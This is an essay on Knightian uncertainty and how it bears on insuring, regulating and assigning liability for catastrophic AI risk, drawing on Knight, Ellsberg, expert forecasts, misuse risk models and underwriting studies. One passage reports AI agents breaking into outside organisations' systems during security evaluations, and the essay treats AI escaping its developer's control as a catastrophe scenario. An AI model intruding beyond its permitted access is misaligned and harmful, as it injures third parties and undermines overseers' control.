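# Knightian uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk, and what it means for pricing that risk and holding firms to account

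## What is Knightian uncertainty, and why would it matter for liability?

Under Knightian uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes, but nobody can give them well-founded probabilities. The term comes from the American economist Frank Knight, who distinguished such uncertainty from risk in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). With risk, people know both the outcomes and their probabilities, as they do with a large pool of house fires. Economists used the idea to explain profit and to study how people bet. Writers on regulation have since applied it to climate change, genetically modified crops and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

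The worry with AI is catastrophes, events in which an AI system causes deaths or damage on a very large scale, or helps somebody to cause them. A chatbot might help a terrorist design a pathogen, or a system might escape its developer's control. Victims would seek compensation from the firm behind the system, and liability law would determine whether the firm owed it. Liability also affects what firms do beforehand, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it and to buy insurance. The insurer then has its own reasons to look at what the firm is doing. Much of this depends on probabilities. If AI catastrophes have none, it becomes unclear what anyone can ask of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) before something goes wrong.

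### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight wanted to explain why firms make profits. An entrepreneur hires workers and buys materials at fixed rates today, and sells the product later at whatever price the market then offers. If everyone could foresee that price, competitors would bid up wages and materials until no profit remained. Profit therefore depends on imperfect knowledge of the future.

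Losses can be predictable in total even when no one can predict each one. Knight borrowed an example from the economist von Mangoldt, in which champagne bottles burst in the cellar and no producer can tell which ones will. Because a nearly constant proportion bursts, whether large or small, the producer can treat the loss as a cost like wages and pass it on in the price. The owner of a single building cannot do the same with fire, because the building either burns or it doesn't. An insurer that covers many buildings can, and its policies turn each owner's possible disaster into a fixed yearly cost.

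This requires a probability that somebody can establish, and Knight distinguished three kinds of probability judgment. He called the first a priori. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can calculate the chance of a six, and would learn nothing by throwing it a hundred thousand times. The second is statistical. Nobody can calculate from first principles what share of a town's buildings will burn next year, so somebody has to count past fires and sort the buildings into reasonably similar classes. Knight thought that businesses almost never encounter the a priori kind but deal with the statistical kind all the time.

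The third kind is the estimate. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory will do some calculations, form an opinion about the outcome, and may even put a number on how likely that opinion is to be right. Knight called it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability here, because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no class of similar cases to check the number against. This was his "true uncertainty". Grouping cases can't turn it into a fixed cost, so the entrepreneur has to bear it and earns a distinctive income for doing so.

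Knight's theory thus uses insurability to separate risk from uncertainty, which is one reason it keeps coming up in arguments about liability. But its account of who bears losses fits AI badly. Knight's entrepreneur bears business losses, such as the money spent on a factory that nobody needed. In an AI catastrophe, most of the loss would fall on people with no stake in the firm, and the firm would bear that loss only if the law required it to.

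Knight saw the border between risk and uncertainty as gradual. He described a range from a well-sorted group of lives or buildings to a unique exercise of judgment, and doubted that practice ever reaches either extreme. He also accepted that people form probabilities about unique events, as they constantly do, and held that for a person facing one isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable. Such a personal degree of belief, expressed as a probability, is now called a credence. Many people have a credence about AI catastrophe. Knight's distinction raises the question of whether there is a basis for these credences that would let an insurer or a court rely on them, and researchers disagree about that.

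The British economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these matters, and that there is no scientific basis for calculating their probability.

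People must act despite this uncertainty, and Keynes listed three habits that let them appear rational when they do. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, assume that current prices already reflect future prospects, and copy what everyone else believes. He had a low opinion of all three, because a view of the future with such a weak basis can change suddenly and violently. An underwriter who inferred that AI is safe from the absence of a catastrophe so far, or from the calm of other underwriters, would be relying on these habits.

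### From risk to ignorance

There are several states between knowing the odds and knowing nothing, and people arguing about AI often shift from one to another. Four terms are enough here. The AI examples are invented.

Risk, in Knight's sense, means knowing what can happen and how often. A champagne producer faces risk when it knows roughly what share of its bottles will burst. So does a shop whose customer-service chatbot handles a million conversations a month and, in about two of every thousand, promises a refund that the customer is not due. The shop can budget for these mistakes because it knows how often they happen.

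Under bounded uncertainty, we know the range a probability lies in but nothing about where in that range it lies. Suppose a firm tests whether outsiders can trick its AI agent into leaking customer files. The tests support the claim that between 1 and 20 per cent of serious attempts will succeed in real use, but nothing more exact. The wider the range, the more bounded uncertainty differs from risk. A range of 4 to 4.1 per cent is as good as a known probability for most purposes, while a range of 2 to 98 per cent is barely better than no information.

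The chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control within ten years and kill a great many people is usually treated as a case of pure Knightian uncertainty. We can easily describe the outcome, but we have no record of such events to count and no set of equally likely cases, like the faces of a die, from which to calculate a probability.

Under ignorance, people cannot even list the possible outcomes. For example, AI systems that nobody has yet designed may interact in markets or armies and cause a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. The example cannot be more specific, because describing the harm would require someone to have thought of it.

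A danger can move along this scale as people learn more about it. Motor accidents were once a novelty, and insurers now have statistical tables for them. Such tables usually come from collecting cases, which is hardly possible for catastrophes because each case would be a catastrophe. Near misses and laboratory tests may serve as partial substitutes, but someone has to judge how closely they resemble a real catastrophe, and that judgment is again an estimate in Knight's sense.

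### Ellsberg's two urns

For decades, many economists doubted that Knight's distinction had any effect on behaviour. One school, following the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage, proposed inferring people's probabilities from their bets. Someone who accepts odds of two to one against an event shows a credence of one third in it, whatever the evidence behind it. If each person's bets were consistent with one set of probabilities, the uncertainty Knight called unmeasurable could be measured.

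Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described inconsistent choices involving two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn I has anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, and the player does not know how many. Urn II has exactly 50 of each colour. The player wins $100 for drawing the chosen colour and nothing otherwise.

Asked to pick a colour within either urn, people typically do not care which they get. Asked to pick an urn, most prefer Urn II if they are betting on red. Most also prefer Urn II if they are betting on black. Each choice looks sensible taken alone, but no single probability can explain both. Write *p* for the player's credence that a ball from Urn I is red, so that the credence in black is 1 − *p*. Then:

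- a preference for Urn II when betting on red requires 0.5 > *p*;
- a preference for Urn II when betting on black requires 0.5 > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 0.5.

No value of *p* can explain this pattern, because it would have to be both below and above one half. Ordinary risk aversion, a dislike of gambles, cannot explain it either, since the prizes are identical and a player with *p* = 0.5 would be indifferent between the urns. People appear to dislike not knowing the odds. Decision theorists call the lack of known odds in Urn I "ambiguity" and the preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion".

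The evidence in the original paper was informal. Ellsberg relied on many answers gathered under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he also cited an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman with similar results. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which equally breaks Savage's rules, and some people were indifferent throughout. According to Ellsberg, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought that people who break the rules need more practice in following them. Ellsberg was more interested in the fact that many reasonable people, after reflection, did not wish to follow them.

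Two dangers with the same best-guess probability may therefore be priced differently if whoever takes them on dislikes unknown odds. Economists have built formal models of that dislike and used them to compare liability rules. Urn I is a mild case of unknown odds, because a player who could draw from it a few hundred times, putting the ball back each time, would learn roughly what it held.

### Where prices and duties use a probability

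An insurance premium is the price a policyholder pays in advance for the insurer's promise to cover a loss. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year. The insurer expects ten fires and $3 million in claims, so each owner must pay $300, plus a share of the running costs and of the capital cost, which is what the insurer must earn on the money it sets aside for very large claims. If the fires are independent, the yearly number will typically differ from ten by about three. With a million houses, it will typically differ from the expected 1,000 by about 32, so the typical error falls from roughly a third of expected claims to about 3 per cent. The insurer also uses the probability of loss to divide the total among policyholders. Knight observed that an insurer has to be able to tell policyholders, with some plausibility,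 that each is paying in line with their own chance of loss.

Knight thought insurers could cover some risks without statistics on them. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, covered businesses in case a royal coronation did not take place on schedule, and guaranteed the weather in places with no records. Knight described such rates as "almost pure guesswork", yet found that conservative and competent guesses brought in enough to cover the losses, because errors on unrelated ventures offset one another. That can work only if no single loss is big enough to use up the premiums from all the other ventures. Knight also named obstacles to insurance other than a lack of statistics. One is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once somebody else bears the loss. It is worst where the danger lies in the policyholder's own decisions and the insurer cannot observe them.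 Another is that losses can come in groups, as when a fire spreads.

Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution that the law requires. Economists usually define due care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $2 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The test prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the test would only cut the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, it prevents $50,000 of expected harm, and the developer may skip it. Only the probabilities differ between the two cases, and the comparison can't be made without them. Courts seldom make this comparison explicitly, and more often ask what a reasonable person would have done.

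Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was. A court has to establish what happened, whether the defendant caused it, and how large the loss is, and it can do so without knowing how likely the accident was beforehand. The firm still needs that probability earlier, when it decides which precautions to take. A developer that expects to pay the whole $1 billion will buy the $2 million test if it believes the first pair of odds and refuse if it believes the second. Strict liability therefore shifts the job of estimating the probability from the court to the firm, which may know more about its own system but also has an interest in a low estimate.

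A risk-based rule imposes stricter requirements on more dangerous activities. The regulator sorts activities into levels, commonly by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and attaches heavier duties, such as testing, outside inspection or a ban, to the higher levels. Whoever then decides whether the remaining danger is low enough to proceed may also rely on a probability. A long record makes it possible to check whether a medical device meets a limit of one death per 100,000 users a year. For a catastrophe without a record, neither the firm nor anyone else could show whether the firm had met such a limit.

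### The argument in three steps

From these materials one can build a short argument that firms escape most responsibility in advance:

1. An AI catastrophe has no well-founded probability.
2. An insurance price, a duty of care and a risk-based rule each need one.
3. So nobody can hold a firm to a price, a duty or a rule for an AI catastrophe before it happens.

The middle premise looks too strong. Lloyd's used judgment to price insurance on coronations, and a court can apply strict liability without knowing the probability of harm. A defender of the argument could reply that prices based on judgment require losses that offset one another, and that liability after a catastrophe changes little if the firm could never have paid the damages. That may well be right, but the reply depends on the size of the loss and the limits of the firm's assets, and both would still be problems even if we knew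 the probability.

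## Are the odds of an AI catastrophe really unknowable?

Writers on AI liability sometimes assume that the probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be known. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, states in a single sentence that the probability and severity of AI risks are indeterminate, and calls this Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the problem is worse, because nobody can list all the events that would need a probability. Yet forecasters have published probabilities of AI catastrophe for years, and one school of economists holds that anyone who makes a decision about AI already has one.

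### The case that everyone has a number

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. Following Savage, he wrote in 1976 that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On this view, everyday choices reveal those probabilities just as bets do, so a developer that releases a model reveals the probability it assigns to catastrophe.

This view rests on an argument about betting. Suppose Anna names one price at which she will either buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2050, and another for a ticket that pays $100 if none does. She names $30 and $80. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $110, and since exactly one will pay, she loses $10 whatever happens. If her prices had added up to $90, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her and made $10. Only prices that add up to $100 protect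 her from a guaranteed loss, and such prices are probabilities multiplied by 100. Savage's followers conclude that a rational person has an exact credence about anything she could bet on.

The argument assumes that Anna must name one price for both buying and selling. If she may name two, she can offer to buy the first ticket for $5 or less, sell it for $40 or more, and refuse anything in between. With matching prices for the second ticket, the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit, and Anna has revealed only a range from 5 to 40 per cent, which is bounded uncertainty. Bets also work badly for the worst outcomes, since after human extinction nobody would be alive to collect.

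It is even harder to infer a probability from what a firm does. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a model that might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the developer would have to pay for all the damage, releasing the model makes financial sense only if the developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. If the most it can lose is the $10 billion it has, the release makes financial sense at any chance below 1 in 10. Someone who sees only the release can't tell whether the firm thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely or expects others to bear most of the loss.

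The social theorist Jon Elster accepted that people can always be induced to state a probability, but denied that they should therefore act on it. A political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, he wrote, but nobody would think of acting on it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar point about his two Labradors. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices the dogs make about cars, strangers and odd noises, but the dogs may still have no idea of the real odds. Knight asked whether a probability has a basis in evidence, and a choice doesn't supply one. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

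Elster's example makes the reply look easier than it is, because no decision today depends on what Norway's constitution will be in the year 3000. A developer has to release its model or hold it back, and either way it will act on some view of the danger. Friedman was right about that, but the developer's need for a number doesn't make the number any better founded.

Sunstein also concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation. Regulators can often count past cases, and when they can't, they can usually defend a range, such as a 1 to 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. He still thinks such exotic cases arise and that we are living with some of them. For AI, then, it matters how wide a range the evidence supports.

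### Asking forecasters

The best-known early attempt to estimate the odds was a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the results in 2023. The 169 participants included 80 experts on various global dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. They estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster said about 2 per cent and the median AI expert 12 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 0.4 and 3 per cent. Participants spent months arguing and had incentives to persuade each other, but the two groups hardly converged.

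In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was about 16 per cent. Others got a version that named humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Their median was 10 per cent, even though a catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Respondents evidently held their opinions loosely enough for a change of wording to double the median answer.

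Both estimates rest largely on judgement rather than on a count of past events, such as house fires. Choosing between 2 and 12 per cent therefore means deciding which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record on catastrophes decades away. AI experts know more about the technology, but people who expect AI to be powerful may be more likely to work on it.

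A shorter horizon makes some forecasts easier to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a September 2025 survey of 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from privacy breaches to failures of the AI system itself, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years, under two scenarios. By September 2030, researchers will be able to compare the estimates for common harms with what happened. They will learn much less about the estimates for the rarest harms, because an expert who said 1 per cent and one who said 5 per cent would both have expected the harm not to happen.

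Some analysts use words instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates how AI help with planning could change catastrophic terrorism, using a scale from British intelligence assessments on which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. The authors think it "likely or probable" (roughly 55 to 75 per cent) that such help will increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, and a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40 to 50 per cent) that it will make attacks more severe. These percentages describe the chance that the danger will grow, and they don't show whether to expect an attack once a decade or once in ten thousand years.

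### Building the number from parts

Analysts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps and estimating each one, as nuclear engineers do for reactor accidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts this approach to AI. The method is meant to cover cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. The work started with cyberattacks because these are easier to quantify. Many of the values come from experts because historical data are scarce.

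Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is a ransomware attack by a gang of about ten people on a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in the firm's internet-facing software, copies the files, encrypts them, and demands money. The researchers first estimated the yearly harm without AI:

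1. They assumed that there are about 700 ransomware crews. They estimated that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 80 of those attack firms of this size, that 32 of those both copy and encrypt files, and that about 10 of those get in through software flaws.
2. They estimated how many attacks each gang attempts in a year. The gang's staffing suggested 150, the number of known successes suggested 350, and the gang's need for regular income suggested 400. They settled on 200.
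3. They estimated the chance that an attempt succeeds. The gang has to complete nine uncertain steps, including getting in (60 per cent), running its own code (50 per cent) and encrypting the files (80 per cent). Each percentage assumes that the gang completed the step before. Multiplied together, the nine give 6.4 per cent.
4. They estimated the harm from a successful attack. Recovery costs the firm about $650,000. About 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom, at an average of $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack. The total is roughly $0.8 million.

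The expected harm is then:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The calculation is easy to follow and therefore easy to criticise. For example, the figures of 350 and 400 attempts already assume that about 10 per cent of attacks succeed, so the second step partly depends on the third. Murray and colleagues consider this openness a main benefit of the method, because experts can see exactly where they disagree.

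To account for AI, the researchers asked how each value would change if the criminals had a model that could solve particular hacking tasks from two standard tests. Nine security experts answered for the ransomware case, discussed their answers, and answered again. The researchers also used a language model to simulate five experts. They then drew values at random from the resulting ranges 100,000 times. With the simulated experts and the best AI of late 2025, the most common result was about $103 million a year. One result in twenty was below $8.8 million and one in twenty was above $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much.

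The human experts expected AI to increase the harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. They also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some gave wide ranges when their estimates were far from everyone else's, as one would hope, while others hardly did so. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures at this stage.

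Criminals carry out thousands of ransomware attacks a year, and police forces, security companies and victims all collect data on them. If the range is this wide even for ransomware, the range for an AI catastrophe should be wider still. The method also works poorly for new kinds of attack. The researchers imagine amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, which they assume does not happen today, so the starting number of attackers is zero. Multiplying zero by any factor for AI's help still gives zero. Somebody therefore has to choose a number of future attackers with no past attackers to base it on.

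Models of biological attacks have this problem too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines the risk as *N* × *P* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attacks attempted each year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the expected number of casualties from a successful attack. The authors calculate *P* by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, starting with the choice of pathogen. They give no values for *N* or *H*, so the formula produces no casualty figure. They concentrate on *P* because researchers can in principle measure it and AI affects it most directly.

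If an AI model doubles the chance of completing one stage and doesn't change the others, it doubles *P*, whether *P* was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Researchers could learn how much a model increases a danger without knowing how large the danger is. But even the increase is hard to measure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a 2024 study in which help from a language model made no statistically significant difference to people planning a biological attack, and a 2025 paper from the research organisation RAND which concluded that current models do increase the risk of biological weapons. The two used different methods and measured different outcomes, and AI models had improved between the first and the second.

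*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) estimates the expected casualties per incident when someone uses a model's instructions to build a bioweapon. It estimates how likely the instructions are to work at each step, simulates many attempts, and weights each success by the casualties expected from historical data on similar weapons. Anyone who wants a yearly risk still has to guess how many incidents there will be. Carpenter and colleagues warn against assuming that the worst future event will resemble the worst past one, an objection that could be raised against MOCET's use of historical casualties. They would have teams write detailed disaster scenarios for insurance underwriters to assess.

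*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, using past cases, expert estimates and base rates from comparable events. If AI increased the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, that probability might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. This would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Another version of the report gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

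These numbers are close enough to be useful. A government deciding whether to spend $100 million on screening synthetic DNA orders would probably reach the same decision with either version. But both come from the same framework, so their agreement is little evidence that the framework is right.

### Learning from incidents and from silence

Experience could in principle settle what forecasts and models can't, and it has begun to accumulate for some AI harms. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the testing organisation METR later described in its investigation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Before 2026, forecasters estimating how often AI agents would break into outside systems without permission had to rely mostly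 on laboratory tests and imagination, but they now have real cases to count.

A few incidents give only a rough estimate of how often they happen. If an insurer records three unrelated intrusions in one year, a standard calculation for rare events gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 a year for the underlying rate. The real cases are harder to use, because several may come from one faulty test set-up, outsiders know about many of them only because a developer disclosed them, and next year's agents will be more capable and more numerous. Even so, insurers have priced new risks with little more data than this, and the range should narrow as cases accumulate.

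There are no past cases of AI causing mass deaths from which to estimate a rate. An intrusion could be an early step towards such a catastrophe, so a forecaster who thought agents would never leave their test environment should now be more worried. But nobody has data on how often intrusions lead to mass deaths, and the chance that one does could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million.

The absence of catastrophes is evidence too, and we can calculate how strong it is. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* every year, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 95 per cent confidence, we can rule out any *p* for which this is below 5 per cent. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so we have had about four years without a catastrophe. If *p* were 53 per cent, the chance of that would be 0.47<sup>4</sup>, or just under 5 per cent. We can therefore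 rule out only yearly chances above about 53 per cent.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

It would therefore take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000. Ruling out even the higher figure in GovAI's first version, 1 per cent a year, would take about 300 years. Both calculations assume that the danger stays the same from year to year. AI systems have changed too much for a year without a catastrophe in 2023 to be evidence about 2027, so the real evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The record is no use for estimating the chance of human extinction, because anyone alive to check it will find that no extinction has happened.

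People who start from a credence and update it face this problem too. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Four years without a catastrophe have a probability of 96.1 per cent in the first case and 99.6 per cent in the second, so seeing them should raise her credence in the lower figure only from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. For now, her conclusion depends almost entirely on what she believed at the start.

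### Good enough to act on, but not to enforce

For at least some AI harms, our uncertainty is not purely Knightian. For ransomware there are data, though the range of estimates is very wide. For a mass-casualty attack there are forecasts and models, but their results depend heavily on who is asked and what the analyst assumes. A careful person can still form a credence from this evidence and act on it. Suppose a developer's head of safety thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe in its first year. She can't prove this, but it is a good reason to delay the release.

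Suppose a law forbids any release with a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 1,000, and the firm submits an estimate of 1 in 5,000. A regulator who suspects that the true figure is 1 in 200 would struggle to show it, because a year without a catastrophe is almost certain under either number. A second panel of experts might well disagree with the firm's panel, but the regulator would have no record to show that the second panel was right. The firm could also choose experts who tend to give low estimates, and the ransomware study shows how much the choice of experts can matter.

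The regulator could check parts of the firm's estimate of 1 in 5,000. It could find out whether the firm tested its model's ability to help people through a particular stage of making a pathogen, repeat the test, and compare the results. But the estimate also depends on how many people will try to make a pathogen and how many would die if they succeeded, and those numbers would still be matters of opinion.

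## Why do insurers decline catastrophic AI risk instead of charging more for it?

In 2026 dozens of American insurers asked for permission to remove AI from their ordinary policies, and the few that sold AI cover limited it to sums that a catastrophe would use up at once. Unlike a regulator, an insurer that doubts a firm's estimate of the risk doesn't have to defend a better one. If it believes that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, it can charge for 1 in 100 and let the customer accept or refuse. Knight's underwriters at Lloyd's priced coronations in roughly this way. On this simple account, unknown odds should lead to high prices, and it isn't obvious why they would lead insurers to refuse cover.

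### What $100 billion of cover would cost

As with house insurance, the premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + capital cost

The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. We can ignore the expenses here. An insurer that promises $100 billion needs to have that money or a reliable way of getting it. The investors who provide it may lose all of it, so they expect to earn more than government bonds pay. Suppose they want an extra 8 per cent a year. That extra return is the capital cost.

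Suppose a frontier developer asks for $100 billion of cover for one year. The insurer knows only that the chance of a claim for the full sum lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent.

| Yearly chance of a claim | Expected loss | Premium if the capital cost is $8 billion | Premium if the capital cost is $80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $8.01 billion | $90 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | $9 billion | $1.08 billion |

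If the insurer holds the whole $100 billion for this one customer, the capital cost is $8 billion a year. Raising the expected loss from $10 million to $1 billion then raises the premium by only about 12 per cent, so the insurer could quote $9 billion without a precise estimate of the odds. But few customers would accept. A firm that can afford $9 billion a year could save the money instead and have $100 billion within twelve years, even without interest.

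If 100 customers with unrelated risks could share the same $100 billion, each would pay a hundredth of the $8 billion capital cost, or $80 million. The odds would then determine most of the price, and the premium at 1 per cent would be twelve times the premium at 0.01 per cent.

A mistake about the odds also becomes more dangerous. Suppose the insurer assumes the chance of a claim is 0.01 per cent and charges all 100 customers $90 million, which brings in $9 billion a year. If the true chance is 1 per cent, it will receive one $100 billion claim a year on average. In about a quarter of years it will receive two or more, and it has the money for only one.

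Unknown odds and scarce capital are therefore separate obstacles, and how much they matter depends on whether the same capital can back many customers' policies. AI customers may not be able to share capital this way, because there are only a few frontier developers, and thousands of other businesses build their products on the same few models. If one flaw could produce claims from all 100 customers in the same week, the insurer would need $100 billion for each of them, and the price would return to more than $8 billion.

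### Losses with no average

The example fixed the claim at $100 billion, but a real AI catastrophe could cost $1 billion or $10 trillion. Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss is 1 in 100, and each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely. Each size then adds $10 million to the expected loss. If there is no largest possible loss, the expected loss is infinite, so no premium is high enough for unlimited cover.

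Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. In the standard model, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)<sup>α</sup>, where *m* is the smallest possible loss. The smaller α is, the more likely very large losses are, and when α is 1 or less, the losses have no finite mean. Past claims are then a poor guide to future losses, because their average never settles on a fixed value and each new record loss can push it far higher.

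Pooling can even increase each insurer's risk. The Lévy distribution, whose tail has an α of one half, is an example. If two insurers each hold an independent risk with this distribution and split both equally, each insurer's loss has the same distribution as twice its original loss. Each is now exposed to two possible giant losses, and halving those losses doesn't offset the greater chance of suffering one.

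A limit on the policy makes the insurer's expected payment finite. If the insurer in the first example pays at most $100 billion, losses of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion add $30 million to its expected payment, and all larger losses together add about $1.1 million. Insurers put a limit on almost all the liability cover they sell. Heavy tails can therefore explain why nobody offers unlimited cover against AI catastrophe, but they can't explain why nobody offers $10 billion of cover.

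The economist Martin Weitzman drew a more general conclusion from heavy tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much a society should give up now to be sure of having a little more after a possible catastrophe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In many economic models, its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
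2. If future growth follows a bell curve and we know how wide the curve is, disastrous outcomes are so unlikely that the expected value of the extra dollar stays finite.
3. We don't know how wide the curve is, and have to estimate it from limited data. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with a heavier tail, known as Student's *t*.
4. In that tail, the probability falls too slowly to offset the rising value of the dollar, so its expected value is infinite.

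Let future consumption be e<sup>*Y*</sup>, and let the value of an extra dollar be consumption raised to the power −η. The expected value of that dollar is then the mean of e<sup>−η*Y*</sup>, which is finite if *Y* follows a bell curve and infinite if it follows Student's *t*. Taken literally, an infinite value means society should give up almost everything it has now to secure a little for the worst future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He didn't take the infinity literally, and accepted that putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation removes it. He worried that the answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to choose.

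William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Besides a heavy tail, it requires people to regard the harm as growing without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought this view had absurd consequences, since a society that held it would spend nearly all its income on reducing even a tiny danger of extinction, and no society does that.

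I doubt the theorem can explain what insurers do, whichever economist is right. Weitzman asked what a whole society should pay to avoid ruin, but an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

### How underwriters price unknown odds

Like Ellsberg's players choosing between urns, insurance professionals prefer known odds. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked professional actuaries and other participants to price cover for a small business that might lose money through a defective product. Some saw a reliable probability, while others saw the same best estimate with a warning that it was very uncertain. Participants who set prices as insurers reacted more strongly to the warning than those who played the customer, and the effect was greatest when the loss was unlikely.

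Hogarth and Kunreuther later surveyed several hundred actuaries for *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), and also varied whether the insured products would fail independently or all together. The actuaries set higher prices both when the odds were unknown and when failures were correlated.

In *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes*, Kunreuther, Meszaros, Hogarth and Spranca (1995) surveyed underwriters, who decide whether to accept a customer and at what price. They sent questionnaires to 896 underwriters at 190 insurance companies, and 171 replied. The underwriters priced cover for a factory in an earthquake zone, an underground tank that might leak, and a risk with no description. In the simplest version, experts agreed that there was a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. In other versions, the experts disagreed widely about the probability,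 could give only a range for the loss, or both. When both the probability and the loss were uncertain, the underwriters charged about 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as in the simplest version.

That is a substantial increase, but far short of a refusal to insure. If unknown odds had the same effect on AI insurance, a policy that would otherwise cost $1 million would cost less than $2 million, and many firms would buy it. But the survey is weak evidence about catastrophes, because any insurer can survive a $1 million claim, the underwriters had no money at stake, and four in five of those approached didn't answer.

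Insurers' prices may also depend on whether experts are imprecise or in conflict. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, compared cases where groups of experts agreed on a range of probabilities with cases where each group gave an exact figure and the figures conflicted. American insurers charged more for floods and hurricanes when the experts conflicted, but less for house fires. Forecasts of AI catastrophe look more like the conflicting case, with superforecasters putting the probability at about 2 per cent and AI experts at 12.

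Even an insurer that doesn't mind uncertainty itself has reason to be wary of unknown odds. If ten insurers price the same danger from their own estimates, some too high and some too low, the customer will choose the lowest quote, which probably comes from an insurer that underestimated the danger. The more the estimates differ, the more the winner should expect to lose, so a sensible insurer will add a margin or not quote at all.

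### Removing AI from ordinary policies

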